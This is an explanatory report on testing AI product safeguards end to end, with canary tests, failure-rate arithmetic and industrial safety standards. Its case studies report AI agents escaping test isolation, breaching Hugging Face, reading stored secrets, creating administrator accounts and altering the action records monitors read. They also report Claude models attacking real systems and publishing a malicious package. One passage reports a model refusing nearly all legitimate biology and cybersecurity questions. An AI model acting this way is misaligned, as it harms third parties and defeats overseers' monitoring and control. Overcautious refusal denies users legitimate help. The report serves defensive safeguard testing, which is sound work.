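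Every flip from right to wrong in this study is a classifier error, because the classifier received the harmful content and misclassified it. But what the product sends to the classifier is part of the cause. The shop could send the customer's message before adding any documents, as in the study's comparison condition, and check the documents separately. This would avoid the flips on requests but require a second check. The choice is harder for replies, because the classifier may be unable to identify what a reply refers to without the documents.

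The researchers tried two simpler remedies, with little success. They told the guardrails to ignore any documents and judge only the request or the reply, which reduced flips on replies for all five guardrails and on requests for three. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests were for the worse.

When the two general-purpose models were allowed to reason for longer before answering, the larger model's flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. The smaller model used up its text allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. A product that fails open would let those requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed would make the shop turn those customers away.

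## What has gone wrong when AI safeguards were present but did not act?

Liao's 18 faults were in software frameworks, so they could not show what happens when a safeguard fails in actual use. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea. Microsoft has acknowledged the fault in the first. The accounts of the second and third come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies responsible, although outside researchers examined part of the OpenAI case. The fourth is a lawsuit whose allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

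### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a worker's emails and documents. An organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these policies.

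Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an article for administrators of Microsoft's software. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those two folders despite their labels. A fix was rolling out by 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish by the 24th. The fault may be older than the first complaint, and Office365ITPros wanted Microsoft to explain whether it had always existed or had come with a later change.

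The email was labeled and the policy was in place, but Copilot still included the email. The term "code issue" does not show whether the software failed to read the label in those folders or read it and did not act on it.

After the fix had arrived, Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. This reply is more informative than an empty result, which might only have meant that Copilot's search had missed the email. The same test would probably have exposed the fault in January, because a sent email goes straight into Sent Items.

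A slightly different test could have missed the fault. If an administrator sent a labelled email to a colleague, who then asked Copilot about it, the test would pass, because the colleague's copy is in the inbox and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected. To find the fault, the sender also has to ask Copilot about the sent email, and then about a labelled draft that hasn't been sent.

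Microsoft says users saw only what they were already authorised to see. It told a technology column carried by WFMD, a US radio station, that the user had written the emails and stored them in their own folders. If so, the fault did not reveal secrets to other people. But the policy was supposed to keep labelled emails away from Copilot, even when the person asking was allowed to read them. A law firm that had promised a client to keep the client's documents out of AI tools could have broken that promise even if no unauthorised person read them.

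The warning to customers was weak too. The Stack reports that the advisory went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until a news site wrote about it. In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which would not tell an administrator that a data protection policy had failed. An Office365ITPros writer who ran an affected system learned of the problem from a reader's comment.

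### The alert that did not stop OpenAI's test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but they left it. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the following sequence of events.

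| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual scanning of the internal network | On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared internal service | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, shut it down and cancel the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | None reported | After repairs, cybersecurity tests resume |
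| 8 July | None reported | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | None reported | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |

The detector worked on 27 June, and responders traced its alert to ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the internal service as an improvised message board, but staff let the test continue. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have expected a hacking test to look suspicious, which would make a real warning easy to dismiss. The findings also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who more than a week later did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

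Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations and closed the weaknesses it had found. The agents' first few attempts to reach outside addresses then failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the start of the earliest restarted run in its data at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet again about three hours later, by another route. An earlier stop would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find that route as well.

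Two tests could have exposed these weaknesses beforehand. The first is a response drill, in which someone raises a realistic alert without telling staff in advance and measures how long they take to stop the run. Before restarting on 7 July, OpenAI could also have had a team try to reach a harmless outside server by any means, not only through the routes it had just repaired.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test. According to OpenAI, during that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created an administrator account.

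*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and notes that the company did not learn of the breach until a week later. That fits 8 to 13 July, when OpenAI reports no alerts. But on 27 June an alert reached staff and they let the test run, a decision that a better detector would not have changed.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so the human part of the safeguard in effect fails closed. If this rule had applied on 19 July and someone had received the alert immediately, the test would have stopped by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

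### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have stopped the agents?

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products to measure the most its models could do. The classifiers therefore did not fail, but without them, isolation and monitoring were the main protection.

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Its evidence covers different parts of the chain.

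| Safeguard | OpenAI's finding | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity tasks | They would have flagged high-risk responses from ExploitGym | Whether they would have stopped every dangerous run in time |
| The software and instructions around Codex, OpenAI's coding product | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop to under 1% of its earlier level | Whether the remaining attempts could still have caused a breach |
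| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run tested | What the agents would have tried after a block |

OpenAI calls the last two findings preliminary. The Codex experiment is the closest to an end-to-end test, since it measured how models behaved with the product's software around them. Running auto-review on recorded actions is a component test, which shows what the reviewer would have flagged but not what the agent would have done next. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident to be highly persistent, so it might have kept trying. Auto-review may also respond by asking the user for confirmation, but an automated test with thousands of agents has no user watching each one.

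Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so about seven would remain if the reduction applied evenly, and a single agent made the discovery that drew in hundreds of others. But a smaller group would have had fewer chances to make that discovery.

The independent investigation does not settle whether OpenAI's claim is correct. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that it seems likely the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. This untested judgement gives OpenAI's claim some support, but blocking many actions might not have prevented the breach.

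The two reports also seem to disagree about whether agents tampered with the records a monitor would read. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents had made the record of an action differ from what happened. They may be referring to different logs. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts, so a monitor might have caught the preparations. But a safeguard that relied only on the altered record would have checked the wrong action.

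OpenAI could test its claim more directly by repeating ExploitGym in a securely closed environment with all its product safeguards on. It would then count how many runs continue after a safeguard flags them.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

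The models had to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of data. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

Nobody had checked every possible connection before the tests began, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

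In the missing test, a technician tries to open a harmless outside page from the test environment before a run starts and confirms that the attempt fails. The technician should repeat this on every machine the model can get into, because an open connection may exist on a machine other than the one where the model starts.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute, because a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

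Some transcripts contained a clear warning, but nobody was reading them at the time. In all four of the six runs that used Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, yet the attack continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public registry's own security system removed it.

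An internal research model eventually stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The model also stopped too late, after it had already entered a company's system. A monitor that read the model's reasoning as the model wrote it could have alerted someone sooner, but this would have helped only if that person had the authority to stop the run.

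Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but gives no test results to support this. When it published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR.

### Flags without intervention in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them, and that OpenAI's automated systems flagged his messages but nobody intervened. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents also claim that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it on requests for copyrighted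 material, but chose not to use it for self-harm.

If this is accurate, the classifier worked, but the company had not connected its finding to a sufficient response. An end-to-end test might still have passed if OpenAI's requirements did not call for such a response. The mistake would then be in the specification, as with the fuel tank whose trip was set too high. To find it, a tester would have to start from the danger to the user. Clinicians could write a conversation showing signs of serious risk, and a tester could run it from a test account over several days, checking how ChatGPT responded and whether a trained person received an alert in time to help.

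On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The company said its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse." These plans do not confirm the parents' account of what happened.

Reviewing every flag by hand would take many people. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them involve someone in serious danger. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce about 10,900 flags a day, 900 of them real. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 114 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers could start with accounts flagged repeatedly, which are more likely to involve a real emergency than accounts flagged for a single ambiguous message.

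Another family has sued OpenAI over the death of their 15-year-old son in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegations that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, that OpenAI was technically able to flag dangerous conversations, and that it did not alert his parents or the authorities. These allegations are also unproven. If they are true, there may have been much more time to respond than in the other cases, and even an alert that took a day to reach someone could have left time to act.

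In January 2026 a California judge ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with similar lawsuits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers said the total could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expects the litigation could last years. By early August Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

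Coordinating the cases lets them share discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. OpenAI's internal records could show which of Adam Raine's messages its systems flagged, whether anyone saw the flags, and what the company's rules required them to do.

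## How can the safeguards of an AI product be tested end to end?

A more accurate classifier would not have kept labelled emails out of Copilot's summaries or closed the internet connection in Anthropic's tests. To find faults like these, a team can send a harmless marker, or canary, through the finished product. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every route by which content enters the product, leaves it or leads to an action.
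2. Beside each route, write down the safeguard that should cover it.
3. Place a canary on that route and nowhere else.
4. Check in the safeguard's own records that it received and flagged the canary.
5. Check separately that the block, alert or other action followed.

For the online shop's assistant, which can cancel orders, the list might begin like this:

| Route | Safeguard | Canary | Sign that the action followed |
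|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Input check | A marker phrase in the message | The first agent never starts |
| Retrieved document | Document check | The phrase in a test document that the search will find | The model's input does not include the document |
| Tool call by the second agent | Tool guardrail | An attempt to cancel a protected dummy order | The order is still in the database |
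| Streamed reply | Output check | A stand-in for the model that returns the phrase | The phrase never appears on the screen |
| Overnight retry of failed requests | The same checks as during the day | The phrase in a request that the tester made fail | The retry stops |

The last row is easy to forget. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setting that passes a request to a second model when the first model's safety classifier declines it. Developers have to configure the setting on every route, including retries, error recovery and background jobs, and it does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool. The setting reduces unnecessary refusals rather than protecting users from harm, but any safeguard that developers attach to individual requests can be missing in the same places.

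If the marker phrase is in both the customer's message and the retrieved document, the input check will block the request, and the test will pass even if the document check is disconnected. Liao gives the same reason for not using an ordinary attack prompt as a canary. Such a prompt may put the forbidden content in every field, in which case both the faulty and repaired versions of the software catch it.

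If the product blocks the canary but the safeguard has no record of it, something else stopped the request and the safeguard remains untested. The team should also send the same content without the marker and confirm that it gets through, because a product that refuses everything would pass every canary test.

To check the tool call, the tester looks in the order database instead of relying on the assistant's reply, because the assistant might tell the customer that it cannot cancel the order after it has already done so. Payzun and colleagues warn that a correct-looking answer can hide a wrong tool call or a breach of policy, and they recommend examining the full record of an agent's steps as well as its final output.

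### What simpler tests miss

Liao's canaries for the 18 framework faults included forbidden tool names, fake passwords and snippets of vulnerable code. When a framework held two descriptions of the same event, Liao used a canary to make them disagree and see which one the monitor read. When it was unclear whether a detection would trigger a block, Liao forced a positive result and checked whether a block followed.

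In the earlier five-case comparison, ordinary functional tests missed every fault, and a test that checked only whether the canary reached the safeguard missed two. The full test, which also checks the action and runs before and after the repair, exposed all five. It had to, because Liao counted a fault only if the full test exposed it and confirmed its repair. The comparison is therefore evidence of what simpler tests miss, but not of how often the full test succeeds. Liao also knew from the published repair where to place each canary, whereas a team testing its own product has to work that out from its list of routes.

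Liao's later search of 300 closed proposals is a somewhat fairer test, because Liao fixed the rules before looking at the changes. The method worked on only one case outside the original set. Liao examined only the 27 proposals that matched certain search terms, so it is unknown how many faults those terms missed among the other 273.

### Harmless triggers

Antivirus software has had a standard test file for decades. The EICAR test file, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, is a harmless string of 68 characters that most antivirus products treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip archive within another, so that users can test whether a scanner detects it there.

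The same file can test different routes. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) has a web page that starts downloading the file when opened in a browser. If the download succeeds, the protection on that route is missing or badly configured, even if the scanner would catch the file on a memory stick.

If a virus scanner detects the EICAR test file, the scanner is installed and active. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (AMTSO, 2018) gives this check as the file's purpose. In a conference paper on the file, Abrams (1999) warned users not to think they were learning more than they were. A scanner whose virus list is a year out of date could still recognise the file.

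AI services have no equivalent that is as well established. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a test string that made the service return a refusal. Developers could use it to check that their product handled a reply that broke off partway and showed the user a suitable message. The page no longer lists the string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that it no longer worked as of May 2026 and that people could have misused it to halt a service.

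Developers can still write a mock refusal and pass it to their own software. This tests how the product handles a refusal, but not the connection to Anthropic's service.

Microsoft offers a file of ready-made code that imitates three kinds of suspicious activity, including a phishing link, to set off its security alerts for AI services. The company calls it "the EICAR test for AI workloads". It is mainly useful for checking that the alerts appear, so a team would still need to test whether someone responds.

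A team that runs its own classifier can create a private marker to use as a canary, and make it work only from test accounts so that a stranger cannot use it to shut the product down. But if the software recognises the marker through a special rule, the canary test may pass even when the classifier is offline. A better canary would be a mild, obvious breach of policy that the classifier itself always flags, because it takes the same path as real content.

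### Connection and detection

The team can learn little from canaries about how many harmful requests a classifier misses, so it also needs a large set of realistic harmful requests. If the set has 1,000 requests and the classifier's true detection rate is 95%, sampling error alone is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

The team could try to do both jobs at once by sending the realistic requests through the whole product. This is worth doing, but the results are harder to interpret. Anthropic lists three ways its service can turn down a request: a classifier can stop the reply, the service can reject the input with an error code, or the model can decline in ordinary text. Only the first involves the classifier. If the model declines all 1,000 requests, the product has behaved well, but the classifier might have been disconnected throughout.

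A miss is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have mislabeled the request or never received it. If the team has already sent a canary along that route and seen it stopped, a classifier error is more likely.

### What happens to 10,000 harmful requests

Suppose customers send the shop's product 10,000 harmful requests. Some routes bypass the classifier, so it receives 9,200 of them (92%). It flags 8,740 of those it receives (95%), and the product stops about 8,565 of those it flags (98%).

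```
share stopped = P(reaches) × P(flagged | reaches) × P(stopped | flagged)
              = 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.98
              ≈ 0.86
```

The vertical bar means "given that". These are conditional rates, each measured only on the requests that passed the step before. The team could improve any one of them:

| Change | Reach the classifier | Flagged | Stopped | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
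| None | 9,200 | 8,740 | 8,565 | 86% |
| Stop every flagged request | 9,200 | 8,740 | 8,740 | 87% |
| Raise the classifier to 99% | 9,200 | 9,108 | 8,926 | 89% |
| Cover every route | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,310 | 93% |

Even a perfect classifier would raise the total only to 90%, because it would still never receive 800 of the requests.

A team can easily use the wrong denominator. The classifier flags 8,740 of all 10,000 requests, or 87.4%. If the team mistook this for the classifier's own detection rate and multiplied it by 92% again, it would count the missing 800 requests twice and estimate the share stopped at 79% instead of 86%.

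The 93% is also correct only if the classifier works as well on the new routes as on the old ones. If the new routes carry images and the classifier catches only 60% of the harmful ones, the total is 90%. Covering every route would still be better than raising the classifier's catch rate to 99% on the old routes, as long as it catches more than 46% of the harmful requests on the new ones.

The 92% is the hardest of the three rates to measure, because the classifier's records do not include requests it never received. The team can sample traffic from each route and either have people label it or run the classifier on it separately. But the result applies only to ordinary traffic. Someone who discovers an uncovered route can send every request along it, and the classifier will catch none.

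An average also gives equal weight to all harmful requests. The team might sensibly work on the classifier first if most of the 800 are rude messages, but if they are attempts to delete customer records, covering that route is urgent even if it carries little traffic.

### Making the safeguard unavailable

The shop decided earlier to keep answering questions but refuse cancellations during a classifier outage. The team can test whether the product follows this policy by causing several kinds of outage in a test copy and sending requests during each one.

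| Condition | Question about delivery | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| The product cannot reach the classifier | Answered and counted as unchecked | Refused |
| The classifier answers after ten seconds, against a limit of two | Answered and counted as unchecked | Refused |
| The classifier returns an unreadable answer | Answered and counted as unchecked | Refused |
| The classifier is working again | Answered and checked | Checked, then carried out if allowed |

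The three outages need separate tests because different pieces of code often handle them. A developer may have written a rule for a lost connection but none for an unreadable answer. The last row matters, like the lever at Buncefield, because a product that stays in its emergency mode after the classifier recovers could leave every later question unchecked.

One safeguard can also depend on another. According to Microsoft's *Overview* of its threat protection for AI, the alerts triggered by a user's prompts rely on the company's content filter. Since that filter fails open, an outage could disable both the blocking and the alerts at once. A team that counts on the alerts as a backup should therefore test them by switching off the filter, sending a canary and checking whether an alert arrives.

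Heavy traffic can have a similar effect to an outage. Anthropic says that if the second model is overloaded when the first declines a request, the service does not try the second model and the user gets the refusal. This fails closed, which is safer, but a sudden rise in refusals could overload the second model and leave many legitimate users without an answer. Sending a few requests one at a time would not reveal this, so the team needs to test with the largest number of refusals it expects.

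### After each release and in daily use

Payzun and colleagues recommend targeted retests after a change, and suggest including cases the product handled correctly before, failures the team already knows about, and high-risk situations. Canaries take few enough resources that a team can run them on every route after every release, so nobody has to guess which routes a change affected.

These tests should run on the released product as well as on the development copy. Anthropic warns that a shared setting can get out of sync and leave a request without its fallback, with no visible sign. The development copy may have the right setting while the live product has an old one.

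A team can continue sending canaries from a test account during normal operation. An hourly canary will reveal a lasting fault after half an hour on average. The canary has to be harmless even if the safeguard fails, which is why the shop uses a dummy order. The team should exclude canaries from its statistics on real misuse but keep their alerts, which are part of the test.

A safeguard can fail without producing an error, so ordinary monitoring can miss the failure. Anthropic's service returns refusals with the success code 200, so a dashboard that counts errors will not show them. In batch processing, it also lists refused requests as "succeeded". Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two numbers.

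The shop can compare flagged requests with blocks in the same way. If the classifier flags 1,000 requests a day and the product blocks 980, the overall rate is 98%. But the 20 that weren't blocked could include every flagged refund request, so the team needs separate counts for each route. These counts won't reveal a route that bypasses the classifier, because its requests are neither flagged nor blocked. The team can detect the bypass only with a canary or a sample of that route's traffic.

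*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attempts to measure how often AI systems fail silently. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and includes only failures that eventually became public. The paper also defines AI systems broadly, and one of its opening examples is the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software. The figure is too uncertain to apply to any particular product, but it is a reason not to treat a dashboard with no alerts as proof that a safeguard works.

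### Timing the human response

EICAR says its file can also be used to create a false virus incident that tests an organisation's procedures. An AI company can do the same with a canary that sets off a real alert. One or two people know about the drill in advance and can call it off, but the on-call staff are not told.

Suppose an agent with access to the shop's customer database could copy all of it in 20 minutes. In a drill, the tester has an agent begin copying a dummy database and records when each step happens:

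| Event | Minutes after the copying starts |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | 1 |
| The engineer on call opens it | 9 |
| The engineer decides to stop the agent | 16 |
| The agent loses its access | 23 |

Everyone responded correctly, but the agent finished three minutes before it lost access. The last step took seven minutes because the engineer had to find a colleague with permission to cut the agent off. If the engineer had that permission and could act in one minute, the total would fall to 17 minutes and the drill would pass. A rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff up to 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, would be too slow for this product.

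The time taken by the first step can also vary. A reply in *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure*, a page on Microsoft's support forum, says that alerts from some sources can take longer to appear than others, but that AI alerts appear in near real time. A team should time each type of alert it relies on, including at night and at weekends.

Some drills should look like routine activity, because staff may investigate a real warning and still let the work continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. In August, OpenAI said that monitors now read its Astra model's written reasoning and trigger a security response to review and interrupt high-risk activity. A drill for this system would run from the first risky line of reasoning until the activity stops. A drill that checked only whether an alert reached the security team would not test the staff's decision about whether to stop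 the activity, which went wrong in June.

### Safeguards on and off

A test with every safeguard on shows how the product behaves but not why. If an agent completes four out of 100 harmful tasks, the safeguards may have stopped the other 96, or the model may have been unable to do them. To measure how much the safeguards contribute, testers can run the same tasks with them off. If the model then completes 40, the safeguards prevented about nine-tenths of the harmful tasks it could otherwise complete. If it completes five, they made little difference on these tasks.

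Turning off one safeguard at a time can reveal a broken one whose failure was masked by another. If the results do not change when the team switches off the output check, either the remaining safeguards catch the same requests or the output check was never working. The team can find out which by sending a canary through the output check.

Testing a model with its safeguards off can also show what it might do if they failed. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described unauthorised actions by models during its cybersecurity tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 such actions in ten runs. The models had internet access, and AISI had disabled the filters for cyber misuse. OpenAI says the incidents involving its models occurred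 under conditions that did not reflect ordinary use. The results therefore indicate what the filters need to stop, but not how often such actions would occur in a product.

With safeguards on, evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how two companies scored Claude Fable 5, a model that can pass declined requests to an older one. Artificial Analysis found that the older model answered about 8% of its tasks, and included those answers in the score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity. A test that sent only harmful requests would have missed these refusals of legitimate requests.

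Refusals are easy to miscount because different software can give them different names. Anthropic's service marks a refusal as `refusal`, while UK AISI's evaluation tool, Inspect, records it as `content_filter` if every model in the chain declines. An analyst who searched Inspect's results for `refusal` could wrongly conclude that the classifier had never acted.

### What outside testers have reported

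AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access for the testers, who could use models without some of their usual protections, read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, and switch off individual safeguards to examine parts of the system.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product's engineering, others to fix its policy enforcement or retrain its classifiers. OpenAI found the end-to-end tests especially useful because they uncovered configurations in which malicious content could enter or leave "without triggering moderation". Retraining a classifier would not have fixed these faults, because the content bypassed moderation.

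OpenAI had also switched off its system for banning accounts, so that AISI could keep testing after the safeguards had repeatedly flagged its activity. This helped the testers find more faults, but the tests did not measure the protection that bans provide. OpenAI believes it would probably ban someone who tried the same thing from an ordinary account.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the released version of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI and a second government body also found ways to deliberately get past the safeguards, and the companies involved say they used these findings to strengthen those safeguards.

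Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, with models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic also gave the testers its classifiers' scores. When a request gets through, a tester can use the scores to tell whether the classifier missed it or flagged it and the product allowed it anyway.

Outside testers without such access depend on what the product shows them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it made some of the model's safeguards invisible to users. In June 2026, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly pass to an older model, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Testers can now see whether the service acted on a flagged request. Anthropic had originally argued that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because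 people can probe them.

Most of the published detail about the 2025 tests comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting them favourably. UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the work took place but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. None of these accounts gives the share of routes that testers covered or the share of harmful requests that the finished products stopped, so readers cannot work out the three rates in the 10,000-request example for these products.

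The final configuration can also go unchecked. In 2026 AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated them several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed model.

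## What do standards and laws require of the integrated function?

A new safety function at a process plant normally has to pass an on-site test before anything dangerous enters the plant. Most rules for general AI products do not require an equivalent test of a classifier and the block it should trigger. Companies must describe their safeguards, assess risks or submit to an audit, but they can usually decide whether to test the finished product by sending it a harmful request.

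### Industrial plants and road vehicles

IEC 61511 applies the approach of IEC 61508 to process plants such as the fuel depot. Both standards cover a safety function from the first hazard study until the plant retires the equipment. The 61508 Association's guide to contractors' responsibilities treats the factory test, the validation of the electronic system and the validation of overall safety as separate tasks, so a system that passes the factory test still needs both validations.

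The standards also require a functional safety assessment, in which people independent of the work judge whether the function is safe enough. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says engineers often misunderstand how independent these people must be. The required independence rises with the safety integrity level (SIL). A separate person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation. That organisation can belong to the same company if it has its own management and resources, according to *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* by the controls maker Omron.

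Neither standard is a law, but regulators often accept conformity as evidence that a site meets its legal duties. HSE's *Discipline guidance* lists the documents assessors should look for, including test, commissioning and validation reports. For maintenance and operation, a company can demonstrate that it meets its duties by claiming conformity with IEC 61511 and supporting the claim with documents. Buncefield shows the weakness of relying on documents, since maintenance tests there recorded a working switch.

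A modification triggers an analysis of its effects and new tests, in addition to the scheduled proof tests.

Under ISO 26262, the voluntary standard for electronic safety functions in road vehicles, engineers test the hardware with its software, then the complete system, then the system in the vehicle. A separate validation in the vehicle checks that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle meets them. As in industry, the most critical functions need the most independent reviewers, and engineers must analyze the effects of any change.

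Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262 allows this if the supplier writes down its assumptions and the carmaker checks them. Suppose a radar supplier assumes that the braking computer will detect a lost signal within 50 milliseconds, but the computer takes 200. At 30 m/s, the car travels 4.5 m farther than the supplier assumed before the computer detects the loss, even though the radar meets its own specification.

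### Why a certified part does not certify the function

According to IEC guidance that Omron reproduces, a design may not comply with its target SIL even if every component is suitable for that level. For example, someone may have installed a component incorrectly. A plant therefore can't rely only on buying sensors and valves that suppliers advertise as suitable for a particular SIL.

Intertek (2026), which certifies products, warns that a certificate applies only to a defined function, level and use. The 61508 Association says that anyone choosing a part must understand the whole function as well as the part's failure data, which assume a particular application.

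Suppose a level transmitter fails dangerously once per million hours. In 60% of these failures it sends a current below 3.6 milliamps to report the fault, so its certificate counts only the other 40% as undetected. If the logic unit's program reads the low current as an empty tank, all the failures go undetected. The undetected rate is then 2.5 times the certified figure, even though the transmitter behaves as its certificate describes.

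Nor do parts that each reach SIL 2 guarantee a SIL 2 function, as the earlier calculation for the tank's trip showed.

### Safety components that learn from data

Suppose the maker of the machine with the rotating blade replaces the hinged cover with a camera. A model trained on pictures detects a hand near the blade and cuts the motor's power. The maker can still use the familiar test of placing a dummy hand near the blade and checking that the blade stops in time. But a few successful stops are little evidence that the system will also detect a hand that is gloved, poorly lit or at an unusual angle.

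ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, contains guidance and no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how much they influence the safety function, and sorts the technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but other known methods can make up the difference.
- Class III technology has no known methods that would be sufficient.

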